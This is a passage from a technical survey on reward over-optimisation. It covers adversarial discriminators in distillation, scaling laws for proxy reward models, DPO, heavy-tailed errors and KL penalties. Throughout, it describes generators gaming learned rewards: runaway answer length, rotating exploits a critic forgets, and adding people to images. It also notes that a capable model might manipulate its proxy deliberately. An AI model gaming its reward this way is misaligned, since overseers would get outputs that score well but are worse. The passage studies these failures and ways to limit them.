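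The paper lists three earlier systems with architectures designed for this task, which had SSIM scores of 0.614, 0.747 and 0.762. These scores are only roughly comparable because the test sets differed. The plain network with a learned constraint came close to these specialised systems but did not beat the best of them. The paper's training curves also show the constrained network's loss converging as smoothly as the base model's.

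### Filling the gaps in a sentence

In the second experiment, the generator received templates made by removing random parts of sentences from film reviews. It had to write a whole sentence from each template, with any number of words in each gap. The base model learned to copy the template almost perfectly but filled the gaps badly. Given a template with the word "acting", it wrote "the acting is the acting".

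Here the constraint was a second text network that estimated, from the generated sentence, the probability of the words originally in the gaps. A higher probability meant a higher score. Hu and colleagues specified nothing else by hand. They compared the full method with an ordinary discriminator and with the naive way of learning f, which raises the scores of the model's own samples.

| Model | Perplexity | Judged best |
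|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.30 | 19% |
| With an ordinary discriminator | 30.01 | 20% |
| With a naively learned constraint | 31.27 | 15% |
| With the full method | 28.69 | 24% |

The model performed worse with naive learning than with no constraint, as the argument against naive learning predicts. The ordinary discriminator made almost no difference. The full method lowered perplexity by only about 5%, and annotators slightly preferred its output. For the template ending in "out of 10", the full method produced "I will give the movie 7 out of 10", while the base model produced "10 out of 10".

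The comparison with the discriminator is the most informative because both it and the learned constraint learned during training, but only the constraint was designed to check for something specific. In both experiments, people decided that body parts or missing words should match, and the network learned how to recognise a match. That decision seems to have mattered more than the choice between a GAN-style and a tilted source of negatives. The constraints in both experiments need the true picture or the missing words to compute a score, so they can improve a generator during training but can't be used to check its output afterwards.

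### Imitating a stronger language model

The idea reappeared in language model distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". Companies often sell access to the teacher's text but keep its probabilities private. In that case, developers usually train the student directly on the teacher's answers, so the student never gets feedback on its own answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator to provide that feedback.

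The method is called generative adversarial distillation. The discriminator is built like a standard reward model and starts as a copy of the student. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt using the Bradley–Terry loss, always treating the teacher's answer as preferred. The student learns by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method that samples several answers to each prompt (eight here) and favours those that score above the group's average. Both networks update at every step.

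They also tested a frozen discriminator. They trained a student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data, trained a discriminator on that student's outputs for two more, and then used the discriminator as a fixed reward for a new student. After about 300 steps, the new student's answers had grown to as many as 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's average 329 on the main test set. When the discriminator kept training, the student's answers showed no runaway growth over thousands of steps.

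This fits the table of A and B above. A discriminator trained on the outputs of only one student learns how that student differs from the teacher. If slightly longer answers look more like the teacher's, it will keep rewarding length well after that difference is gone. A discriminator that keeps training gets the long answers as training data and learns that the teacher doesn't write them. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so it probably did little to constrain the student in either case.

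Despite the word "stable", length did change. The largest student, Qwen2.5-14B, averaged 322 tokens before distillation and 439 afterwards, a third more than the teacher. Chi and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to report based on its score and whether its answers were an acceptable length, which hides some of the problem if it occurs late in training.

GPT-4o scored the student's answers against its own reference answers. Adversarial training raised the student's score from 50.0 to 52.1, while ordinary training on the teacher's text raised it to 50.6. The teacher scored 51.7. Because the student has only the teacher to imitate, its higher score is a reason to treat small differences in this measure with caution. In almost all comparisons, human judges also preferred the adversarially trained student more than half the time and rejected it less than 30% of the time.

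The discriminator has to start out well matched to the student. For a 7-billion-parameter student, skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below ordinary training. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a partly on-policy alternative, also notes that adversarial distillation needs this warm-up first. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 48.9 with a discriminator of its own size and 47.8 with one more than twice as large. This is a little surprising, because in the ideal case a better discriminator gives a better estimate of the density ratio. A likely reason is that a discriminator that easily spots every student answer is of little use for picking the least bad of eight bad answers.

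### Learning to reason from experts' answers

*Escaping the Verifier* derives the same tilted distribution and contrastive gradient as Hu and colleagues, with a fixed reference model as the base. It then replaces samples from q* with samples from the current model, on the grounds that training moves the model towards q* anyway. This substitution makes it a GAN-style method in the terms used above.

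The first version of its critic looked at one answer at a time and classified it as the expert's or the model's. This ran into the problem of the flat constraint. As the model approaches the expert, the critic's best possible accuracy approaches chance, and a critic that guesses at random gives the model a noisy reward. The final version compares an expert answer with a model answer to the same question, reasons about them in writing, and may declare a tie. On the mathematical tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and 0.55 for a tie, so it does better by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The model receives 1 when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The same language model serves as both critic and generator.

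One test was a number puzzle in which the model must combine four integers to make 24. The trained model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 54.4% of the puzzles, compared with 40.7% for ordinary training on the expert answers and 57.7% for training with a program that checks the arithmetic. On harder mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.5%, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative that also lacked a checking program. On poems, GPT-5 preferred this model's work to the human poet's in 25.0% of cases, compared with 5.9% for ordinary training.

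None of the paper's ablations freezes the critic. The closest one trains the critic only on the model's latest answers, whereas normally half of its training pairs come from a store of all past answers. Without the store, the critic's reward began to swing violently after about 300 steps. The model cycled through a fixed set of tricks, returning to each one after the critic had lost the ability to recognise it. Eventually the critic rated every comparison a tie and learning stopped. On the harder mathematics, accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with ordinary training.

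If the critic is frozen, the generator can find one weakness and exploit it indefinitely. A critic that keeps training can still be exploited if it trains only on recent outputs, because it can forget how to catch earlier exploits, which lets the generator rotate among several.

The critic remains useful after training, although in theory it wouldn't be at a perfect equilibrium. The method's developers had the model write 16 answers to each problem and ran a knockout tournament in which the critic judged each pair. Accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. A flat constraint couldn't have picked the better answers, so the model was evidently still some way from matching the experts.

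### Rewards for image generators

Fixed rewards cause similar problems in image generation. PickScore is a network trained on people's choices between generated images. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used it as a fixed reward to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. The average PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but human evaluators rated the image quality lower than before this training.

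Their remedy is to retrain the reward on reference pictures. They noticed that PickScore gives low scores to many high-quality pictures, so their method tracks the average scores of the generated pictures and the references. Whenever the generated average overtakes the reference average, which they treat as a sign of exploitation, the method updates the last two layers of PickScore's image network, using references as positives and generated pictures as negatives. The reward stays fixed between these updates.

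The generator trained this way reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as with the fixed reward, but evaluators preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons with the fixed-reward generator. Models with equal scores can therefore differ a great deal in quality. Retraining the reward didn't entirely remove PickScore's faults. Mao and colleagues report that the retrained version still tended to give up some image quality for looks compared with the original generator.

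Only the retrained reward had access to the reference pictures, so the comparison doesn't quite isolate the effect of training the reward instead of freezing it. A stronger image generator, Qwen-Image, made eight reference pictures for each prompt, so the method is also a kind of distillation. But access to the pictures can't fully explain the result, because ordinary fine-tuning on reference pictures gave a PickScore of only 21.60, slightly below the starting point.

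A second experiment used DINO, a network that turns pictures into general-purpose visual features. Mao and colleagues kept DINO itself frozen and trained a small classifier on its features to tell references from generated pictures. For comparison, they trained another generator on a fixed formula, the similarity between the DINO features of the generated picture and those of a reference. Evaluators preferred the generator with the trained classifier in 66.3% of comparisons on quality and 75.2% on looks. Both rewards used the same features, and both generators learned from references, so this is better evidence for a reward that keeps training. (The two rewards also differ in form, since a classifier doesn't ask a picture to resemble any particular reference.)

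The paper also covers rewards that check whether a picture contains the right text. Mao and colleagues consider such a check unsuitable for adversarial training because it is a fixed procedure, so they left it unchanged and added a second reward, a fixed measure of similarity to a reference picture. Evaluators preferred the look of the resulting pictures in 85.3% of comparisons with a generator trained on the text check alone. This improvement comes from the second reward, since the text check was not retrained.

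*AdaNAT* (2024) trained an adversarial reward model, or discriminator, together with a policy network for image generation, in the hope that a changing reward would resist overfitting. The discriminator also scores each image individually, which FID can't easily do because it is computed over thousands of images. It learns from ordinary photographs, whereas a reward model based on human preferences needs expensive data. *AdaGen* (2026) gives the same reasons for the same design.

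### The moving target

With a fixed f, training aims for one tilted distribution, and a rising score at least means that training is working as intended. When f changes at every step, scores from step 100 and step 1,000 come from different functions, so the average may stay level while the outputs improve, or rise because the discriminator has got worse. Developers therefore need an outside measure to decide when to stop, such as the GPT-4o scores that Chi and colleagues used, and this measure has its own errors.

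*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the target moves. The best discriminator's score is again the logarithm of a density ratio, here between the teacher's answers and the negative examples, so it changes with each update of the student. Suppose there are two kinds of answer, and the teacher gives the first kind 80% of the time while the student currently gives it 20% of the time. If all the negatives come from the current student, the gap between the scores of the two kinds is ln 16, or 2.77. If half the negatives instead come from recent versions of the student that gave the first kind half the time, the gap is only 2.01. The ranking is the same, but a temporary swing in the student has less effect on the reward.

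Ma and colleagues keep a pool of recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from it, without increasing the batch size. The student still learns only from its newest answers. They tested the method with the GPT-5 answers from the earlier distillation work, two students of 7 and 8 billion parameters, three judges and four sets of test questions. The pool improved results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over training the discriminator on new answers only. It also steadied the discriminator, whose accuracy on new answers fell below 50% only once during training, compared with six times without the pool. Below 50%, the discriminator prefers the student's answer to the teacher's more often than not, so the reward pushes the student in the wrong direction.

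Old negatives bias the reward. Suppose that the student in the example has reached the teacher's 80%, while the pool still contains an even mixture. The scores should now be equal, but the first kind of answer keeps an advantage of 0.77, which pushes the student past the teacher until the pool catches up. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate overall if it reduces random error by more than the bias adds, but they don't prove that this condition holds. The measured gains, which are small but fairly consistent, are a better argument for the method.

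Another difficulty is converting the discriminator's scores into the student's update, which *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies as the main challenge. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of the eight answers score 0 and four score 1, the student receives signals of −1 and +1. It receives the same signals if four score 0.50 and four score 0.51. As the student approaches the teacher and the real differences shrink, the division amplifies the remaining differences, which are increasingly noise. *Escaping the Verifier* omits the division.

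Training two networks also takes more computation. *Escaping the Verifier* reports that each step takes 15% to 32% longer than with a checking program, and that more steps are needed because the critic has to learn before its feedback is useful. On poems, the rewards of both the model and the critic kept oscillating, although quality improved overall. The paper suggests that some of this may reflect real disagreement about what makes a good poem. It also says that the critic's preferences may change greatly during training, and that it is hard to extract a stable, readable set of standards from its written explanations.

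## How a learned constraint is over-optimised

Suppose the true values of A, B, C and D in the four-output model are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The constraint function still scores them 0, 0, 1 and 2, so its scores are correct for three outputs and too high for D. The average true value of the model's outputs equals the probability of C.

| α | Average score | Average true value | KL(q*‖p), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
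| 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.020 | 0.274 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 1.623 | 0.193 | 1.213 |
| 3 | 1.880 | 0.089 | 1.831 |

Steering at α = 1 improves the model. At α = 2 the average score is four times its starting value, but the model is slightly worse than before steering. At α = 3 it produces the one good output less than half as often as the base model. Researchers call this stage over-optimisation, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

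The error in f is the same in every row, so something else must make the curve turn. The derivative of ln q*(x) with respect to α is f(x) − E_q*[f], and the average of any quantity v therefore changes at the rate

d E_q*[v] / dα = E_q*[v·f] − E_q*[v]·E_q*[f].

This is the covariance of v and f among the model's current outputs. Replacing v with f gives the variance of f, which is never negative, so the average score never falls. For the true value v, the covariance equals q*(C)·(1 − E_q*[f]). C gains probability while its score of 1 is above the average, and loses it once the average passes 1, at α = 0.97. The correlation between score and true value is 0.45 on the base model's outputs, so f would pass a test there, but it is −0.47 on the outputs at α = 2.

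Zhu and colleagues point out that the same closed form gives the whole curve for any finite set of outputs whose true values are known. The true values of texts aren't known in advance, and asking people about enough texts to trace a curve is expensive.

### Measuring the curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a network in place of people. They treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. Their base model, a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. In each pair, the answer with the higher gold score counted as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then steered the base model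 with one of these proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, above the sponge. This riddle doesn't follow the average trend, and it suggests that the gold model also makes mistakes.

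Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell in a regular way. Gao and colleagues measured distance from the base model as d, the square root of KL(π‖p), where π is the steered model. They set the base model's average score to zero, and fitted

R(d) = d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where R is the average gold score. In these two formulas, α and β are fitted coefficients, with different values for each method, and have nothing to do with the constraint strength. Roughly, α describes how fast the true score improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down.

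The peak for best-of-n is where the derivative, α − 2βd, equals zero. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β·ln d − β.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

(One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the score peaks.) Since the divergence is d², the gain from best-of-n falls to zero at four times the divergence where it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at e² (about 7.4) times. Under both formulas, the score then keeps falling below the base model's without limit.

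With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score for best-of-n would peak at 1.0 when the divergence is 4 nats. The divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the score would peak at about 150 samples and return to zero at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score for reinforcement learning would peak at 0.90 at about 20 nats and return to zero at about 148.

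Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fitted when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it probably fails near the origin, but they kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. But when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. A model can move away from the base model in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds to the divergence without affecting either score, so greater divergence doesn't show that reinforcement learning exploited the proxy less. A divergence limit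 of 10 nats may therefore be safe for one method and too loose for another.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better. As parameter count grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, while α stayed nearly constant for reinforcement learning. These trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold score from the proxy's size.

More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below it, proxies of every size were hardly better than guessing. Training for longer on the same comparisons didn't make up for having too few. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes through the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Larger proxies did not cross the threshold with many fewer comparisons than small ones, although Gao and colleagues say this contradicts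 other findings inside OpenAI and may be a quirk of their set-up.

A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from steering than one with 1.2 billion, since its answers were better to begin with. The larger generator did not appear to exploit the proxy's weaknesses faster, as the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This comparison covers only two sizes.

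The result for the KL penalty is perhaps the most surprising, given how much of the theory rests on that penalty. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on the divergence the run reached. A stronger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, so it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At a given divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. That is consistent with the theory of the tilted distribution, in which the distribution has the highest proxy score for a given divergence but not necessarily more of the true property. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

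All these results concern the gap between a small network and a larger one of the same family. The gold model also differs from the people whose judgements it learned, and those people sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. The experiment can't detect either kind of error.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. It starts from the formula for the tilted distribution and solves it for the constraint function:

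f(x) = (1/α)·[ ln( q*(x)/p(x) ) + ln Z ],

where α is again the constraint strength. It then puts the generator π in the place of q* and inserts this f into the Bradley–Terry loss. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, which leaves

−ln σ( (1/α)·[ ln( π(chosen)/p(chosen) ) − ln( π(rejected)/p(rejected) ) ] ).

Only the generator has adjustable parameters. Training does not sample from it, and there is no separate network for it to exploit, so one might expect over-optimisation to disappear.

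DPO can also be over-optimised, according to Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace its logarithmic loss with other functions. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven strengths of the penalty for diverging from the starting model. GPT-4 judged how often a model's summary beat one written by a person. As the models diverged further, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. With weak penalties, the models performed best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

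The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. The largest deteriorated less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Here the same network serves as both the generator and the implied constraint, so a larger model has more capacity for both roles. This is consistent with the finding that generator size hardly matters when the proxy is fixed.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to their own win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, the square root of the divergence, which is the form of the best-of-n formula. The rise and fall therefore seem to occur with other methods too, but the evidence for the logarithmic term is weaker.

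They also checked whether ordinary validation would have revealed the over-optimisation. Within each model size, summary quality had no clear relation to how well the implied constraint predicted preferences on held-out comparisons. In the earlier study, proxies with equal held-out loss had seemed about equally robust, though Gao and colleagues considered that evidence weak. A good score on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how hard a developer can optimise before quality falls.

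### Selecting for noise

The mildest cause of divergence between score and truth is random error. Write the score as f = v + e, where v is the true value and e is an error that has nothing to do with it. Outputs with very high scores tend to have a high v, but they also tend to have had a lucky e. If v and e are independent and both follow normal curves, the average true value of the outputs with score s is

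E[v | f = s] = E[v] + ( s − E[v] − E[e] )·Var(v) / ( Var(v) + Var(e) ).

The fraction is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of v from f, which is their covariance divided by the variance of f. Because e is independent of v, the covariance is Var(v) and the variance of f is Var(v) + Var(e). Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately if e isn't normal but stays within a narrow range.

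Suppose v has a variance of 1, e has a variance of 0.25, and both average zero. The fraction is then 0.8. The best-scoring of 100 outputs has an average score of 2.80 and an average true value of 2.24. Choosing by true value would have given a true value averaging 2.51.

Noise of this kind makes the score too optimistic, but it can't make the curve turn downwards, because the fraction is always positive and so a higher score always goes with a higher average true value. Gao and colleagues therefore use noise to explain why the gold score initially rises more slowly than the proxy score, and look for another explanation for its decline.

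The formula assumes that every output is equally noisy, which may not hold in real comparison data. In the three-option example of Zhu and colleagues, if the worthless option happens to win its only comparison, a generator trained without a KL penalty learns to produce only that option. The error is still due to chance, but it is all concentrated in one rarely compared output. More data does not necessarily fix this. For every dataset size above 500, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-option problem in which, with probability at least 9%, the fitted scores predict new comparisons arbitrarily badly.

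### Outputs unlike the training data

Gao and colleagues expect most of the decline in the gold score to come from outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. The training answers came from the base model, so the harder one optimises, the rarer the chosen answers are under that model and the more their scores depend on extrapolation. The best of 60,000 answers to one prompt is rarer than almost anything in a training set of 180,000 answers to many prompts. On this view, β falls with proxy size because larger networks extrapolate better. That is a plausible interpretation of the curves, but the study does not test it separately.

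DPO has a version of the same problem. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the base model gives the first two equal probability. The data contain two comparisons between these two answers, and each wins one. The loss depends only on the ratio between their probabilities, and it is lowest when they are equal. A generator that gives them 50% each has the lowest possible loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and the third answer 98%. The third answer appears in neither comparison and may be nonsense.

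Conflicting comparisons make this example easy to solve, but Rafailov and colleagues saw the same effect in a small experiment that had none. They trained a network to choose one of three actions at each step of a short sequence, with a single comparison between two sequences as the only preference data. With all three methods, the network came to give substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected sequence fell.

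A separate reward model can also overrate an unseen answer, but it rewards that answer only if the generator produces it during training. In DPO, the constraint and the generator are one network, and any probability that the loss removes from the compared answers moves to other answers.

### Features that stop working at high scores

Extrapolation can go wrong systematically when f relies on a feature that indicates quality only within a certain range. Answer length is the usual example. Suppose the true quality of an answer is 6t − t², where t is its length in hundreds of tokens. Quality rises up to 300 tokens and then falls. If the training data contain only answers of 0, 100 and 200 tokens, with qualities of 0, 5 and 8, a straight line fitted to them rises by 4 for every 100 tokens. At 600 tokens the line predicts a quality of about 24, but the true quality is 0, and the training data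 contain no answers long enough to reveal the error.

Length may also correlate with quality only because they share a cause. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding adds length without information. Gao and colleagues expect this case to resemble noise in their experiments, since the optimisation produces something worthless but not harmful. The first case is worse because the feature itself becomes harmful. In practice the two cases occur together, as in the runaway answers of 1,300 tokens that Chi and colleagues got from a frozen discriminator.

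Penalising length is not enough to prevent over-optimisation. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the trade-off between divergence and win rate changed, but the summaries still deteriorated at high divergence, and the penalty may have made this worse. They also found that length alone predicted more of the implied constraint's score for weaker models and for runs held closer to the base model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the base model, relies more on the simplest features. A tight KL penalty may therefore limit the damage from a shortcut while making the shortcut a larger part of what training achieves.

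The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces such shortcuts to compression. People's preferences about an answer cover many things, including truth, tone and safety, and the constraint function reduces them to one number. Very different answers can then receive the same score, and a generator optimised against that score drifts towards whichever is easiest to produce. The survey uses the term "survivor features" for the traits that the score still reflects, such as wordiness, deferential formatting and high-contrast artefacts in pictures. This account describes many known failures well, but it gives no way to calculate where a particular curve will peak.

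Wang and colleagues also suggest that compression explains why the problem gets worse as generators become more capable. Gao and colleagues found no such effect in the two generator sizes they compared. But both generators were small by present standards, and Gao and colleagues advised against extrapolating because a capable enough model might manipulate its proxy deliberately.

### Heavy-tailed errors

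The failures described above all happen far from the base model. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with some kinds of error in the score, a model can stay arbitrarily close to the base model and earn an arbitrarily high score without being any better.

The condition concerns the tail of the score's distribution, meaning how quickly the probability of exceeding x shrinks as x grows. The distribution is heavy-tailed if

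e^(tx)·P(f > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

A distribution has a heavy tail if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, as when P(f > x) = 1/x². Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

Their first theorem shows that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a distribution with a mean score above M and a KL divergence below ε from the original. The proof raises the probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. As t grows, the gain in mean score stays about the same, because these rare outputs each score at least t, while the divergence shrinks to zero.

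For example, suppose the score f satisfies P(f > x) = 1/x² for x of at least 1, which gives a mean of 2. With a threshold of t = 1,000, outputs above it normally occur once in a million draws. Raising their probability to 1% brings the mean score to about 22, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats from the original distribution. With t = 1,000,000, raising the probability from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also brings the mean to about 22, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

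Kwa and colleagues' second theorem states that if the scores have light tails, a bounded divergence implies a bounded mean, and the gain in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does. For exponentially distributed scores with a mean of 1, raising the mean to 21 requires a divergence of at least 17 nats.

The score is again f = v + e, where v is the true value and e is the error. If v has a light tail, a model very close to the base model can't have a much higher average v. But if the errors make f heavy-tailed, a model just as close to the base model can have any average score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The result doesn't require v and e to be independent. A third theorem extends it from distributions of scores to models that write token by token, provided that each token only extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

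The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. With heavy-tailed scores, Z is infinite at every constraint strength, so there is no tilted distribution for training to approach. The outcome then depends on the details of training, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence would grow together, which leaves room for v to improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target. Making rare exploits more extreme adds little divergence, and they expect the true value to end up near the base model's, though they argue for this without proving it.

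The opposite result needs more assumptions. The average true value of the best model grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks to zero if v and e are independent, both have light tails, v has no upper limit and the distribution of f is continuous. The four-output model shows that light tails alone aren't enough. None of its errors exceeds 2, but the average true value still falls to zero. The model breaks other assumptions, because true value has an upper limit of 1 and the only error is on a worthless output, so v and e aren't independent. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice, and note that weaker conditions that look sufficient often aren't.

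A similar division appears when we keep every output that scores above a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a large n. Suppose v and e are independent, e has a heavy tail of a slightly stricter kind, and the tail of v is sufficiently lighter. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the kept outputs returns to the base model's average, because nearly every extreme score comes from an extreme error. If instead the tail of e falls faster than any exponential and v has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. Heavy-tailed independent errors can therefore make the true value rise and then fall, but only back to its starting level. In the formulas of Gao and colleagues, it falls below that level, which again suggests that the errors depend on the output's quality.

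Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed. The smaller model's scores for sequences of random tokens were also close to normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but a source of random tokens is a less realistic base model than Llama 7B-chat.

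Sampling can easily miss the far end of a tail, so Kwa and colleagues also used gradients to search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored only about 2.2 and was extremely improbable under Llama. A model that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, the same as choosing the best of 1.7 million samples, and its average score would rise by less than 0.03. This is reasonable evidence that heavy tails don't explain over-optimisation in these reward models. It is weaker evidence about other constraints, because a light-tailed score suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and a later reward might have a different tail. Kwa and colleagues also conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

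### Pictures and molecules

In image generation, people can often see which feature the optimisation has exploited. Liu and colleagues used their reward for partly denoised images to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 by reinforcement learning, and tracked PickScore as an outside check. Both scores rose at first, but late in training PickScore stalled or fell while the optimised reward levelled off or fluctuated. By step 780, the generator was adding people to landscapes, buildings and other scenes whose prompts didn't mention people, and drifting towards anime or illustration when the prompt didn't specify a photographic style.

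The reward apparently gave higher scores to pictures with people in them. This may fairly reflect the comparisons it learned from, and it does little harm when someone has asked for a portrait, but it becomes a fault when the generator can raise its score by adding a person to any picture. Liu and colleagues also found that the reward tended to score an attractive picture with small departures from the prompt higher than a plainer one that followed it exactly. PickScore is also a learned network with known faults, so the point at which it stops rising is only a rough estimate of when quality stops improving.

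Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, attribute part of the problem to how the reward is given to the generator. Reinforcement learning for diffusion models usually scores the finished picture and gives that score to every denoising step. The early steps work on mostly noise and are only weakly connected to the final score, while the late steps can change only details. They argue that rewarding all the steps equally encourages shortcuts such as repeated structures, exaggerated local patterns and a collapse towards a few kinds of picture. They report that, among generators trained to the same aesthetic score, those trained with their method, which gives each stage its own objective, did better on fidelity, diversity and richness of detail. The true quality at a given score therefore depends on the training method as well as on f.

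Molecule generators run a similar risk, but the failure is harder to see. A chemist may steer one with an activity predictor, a classifier trained on laboratory results to predict whether a compound acts on a given protein. Those results cover only compounds that chemists have already made, and checking a new one means making it. A second predictor, trained on a separate part of the results, provides a check without that step. If the optimised molecules score well on the first predictor and badly on the second, the generator may be producing compounds that the first predictor gets wrong.

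Such a gap can have less worrying explanations. In the earlier example of noise, the best of 100 outputs scores 2.80 on the first measure and would average only 2.24 on a second one with independent errors of the same size, yet those outputs really are much better than average. Two predictors trained on few compounds may also disagree about ordinary molecules, before any steering. A gap between the predictors is therefore weak evidence of over-optimisation unless it is larger than the gap for ordinary molecules with equally high first scores. A second score that falls while the first keeps rising would be stronger evidence.

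## Methods that limit over-optimisation

A second predictor can reveal over-optimisation after it has happened. Other methods try to prevent it by changing how the generator is optimised, changing the score, or both. How much a method can repair depends on whether it adds information about the true property that the score lacks. For example, the score in the four-output model ranks D above C although D is worthless, and only such information can reverse that ranking.

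### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far the generator follows the score, but it doesn't correct errors in the score. In the four-output model, D is more common than C even at the best constraint strength, 0.97, and finding that strength requires knowing the true value of some of the outputs. The penalty adds only information about which outputs are likely under the base model, which helps if those outputs are mostly good and the score is most accurate on them.

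A KL penalty can prevent much of the damage from over-optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) steered a language model with a small reward model and used a larger one to measure true reward. The base model's true reward was 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with the best of several KL penalties raised it to 16.81.

Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports a similar result for image generators. The penalty slowed the rise in reward, but at similar rewards, runs with and without it produced images with similar faults, such as recurring colours and templates or missing backgrounds. If this qualitative observation holds generally, the penalty mostly gives developers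 more time to notice the faults, and they still have to decide when to stop training.

The penalty also has to measure the right distance. Some methods steer a diffusion model by optimising the noise for a single picture, and limit how far the noise may move. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows that a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. An earlier method that limited only the noise was given the prompt "generate an image of a fly" and optimised the picture for looks. It returned an attractive picture with no fly in it. *MIRA* instead penalises an estimate of the KL divergence between the distributions of finished pictures, and people preferred its results to the earlier method's in 80.3% of comparisons. This doesn't contradict the bound in the work of Kim, Kim and Ye, which limits the KL divergence between whole distributions of noise, because that divergence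 can't grow when the generator turns noise into pictures. The aesthetic score doesn't take the prompt into account, so a penalty for moving away from the base model, which does, restores some of the information that the score lacks.

### Chi-squared instead of KL

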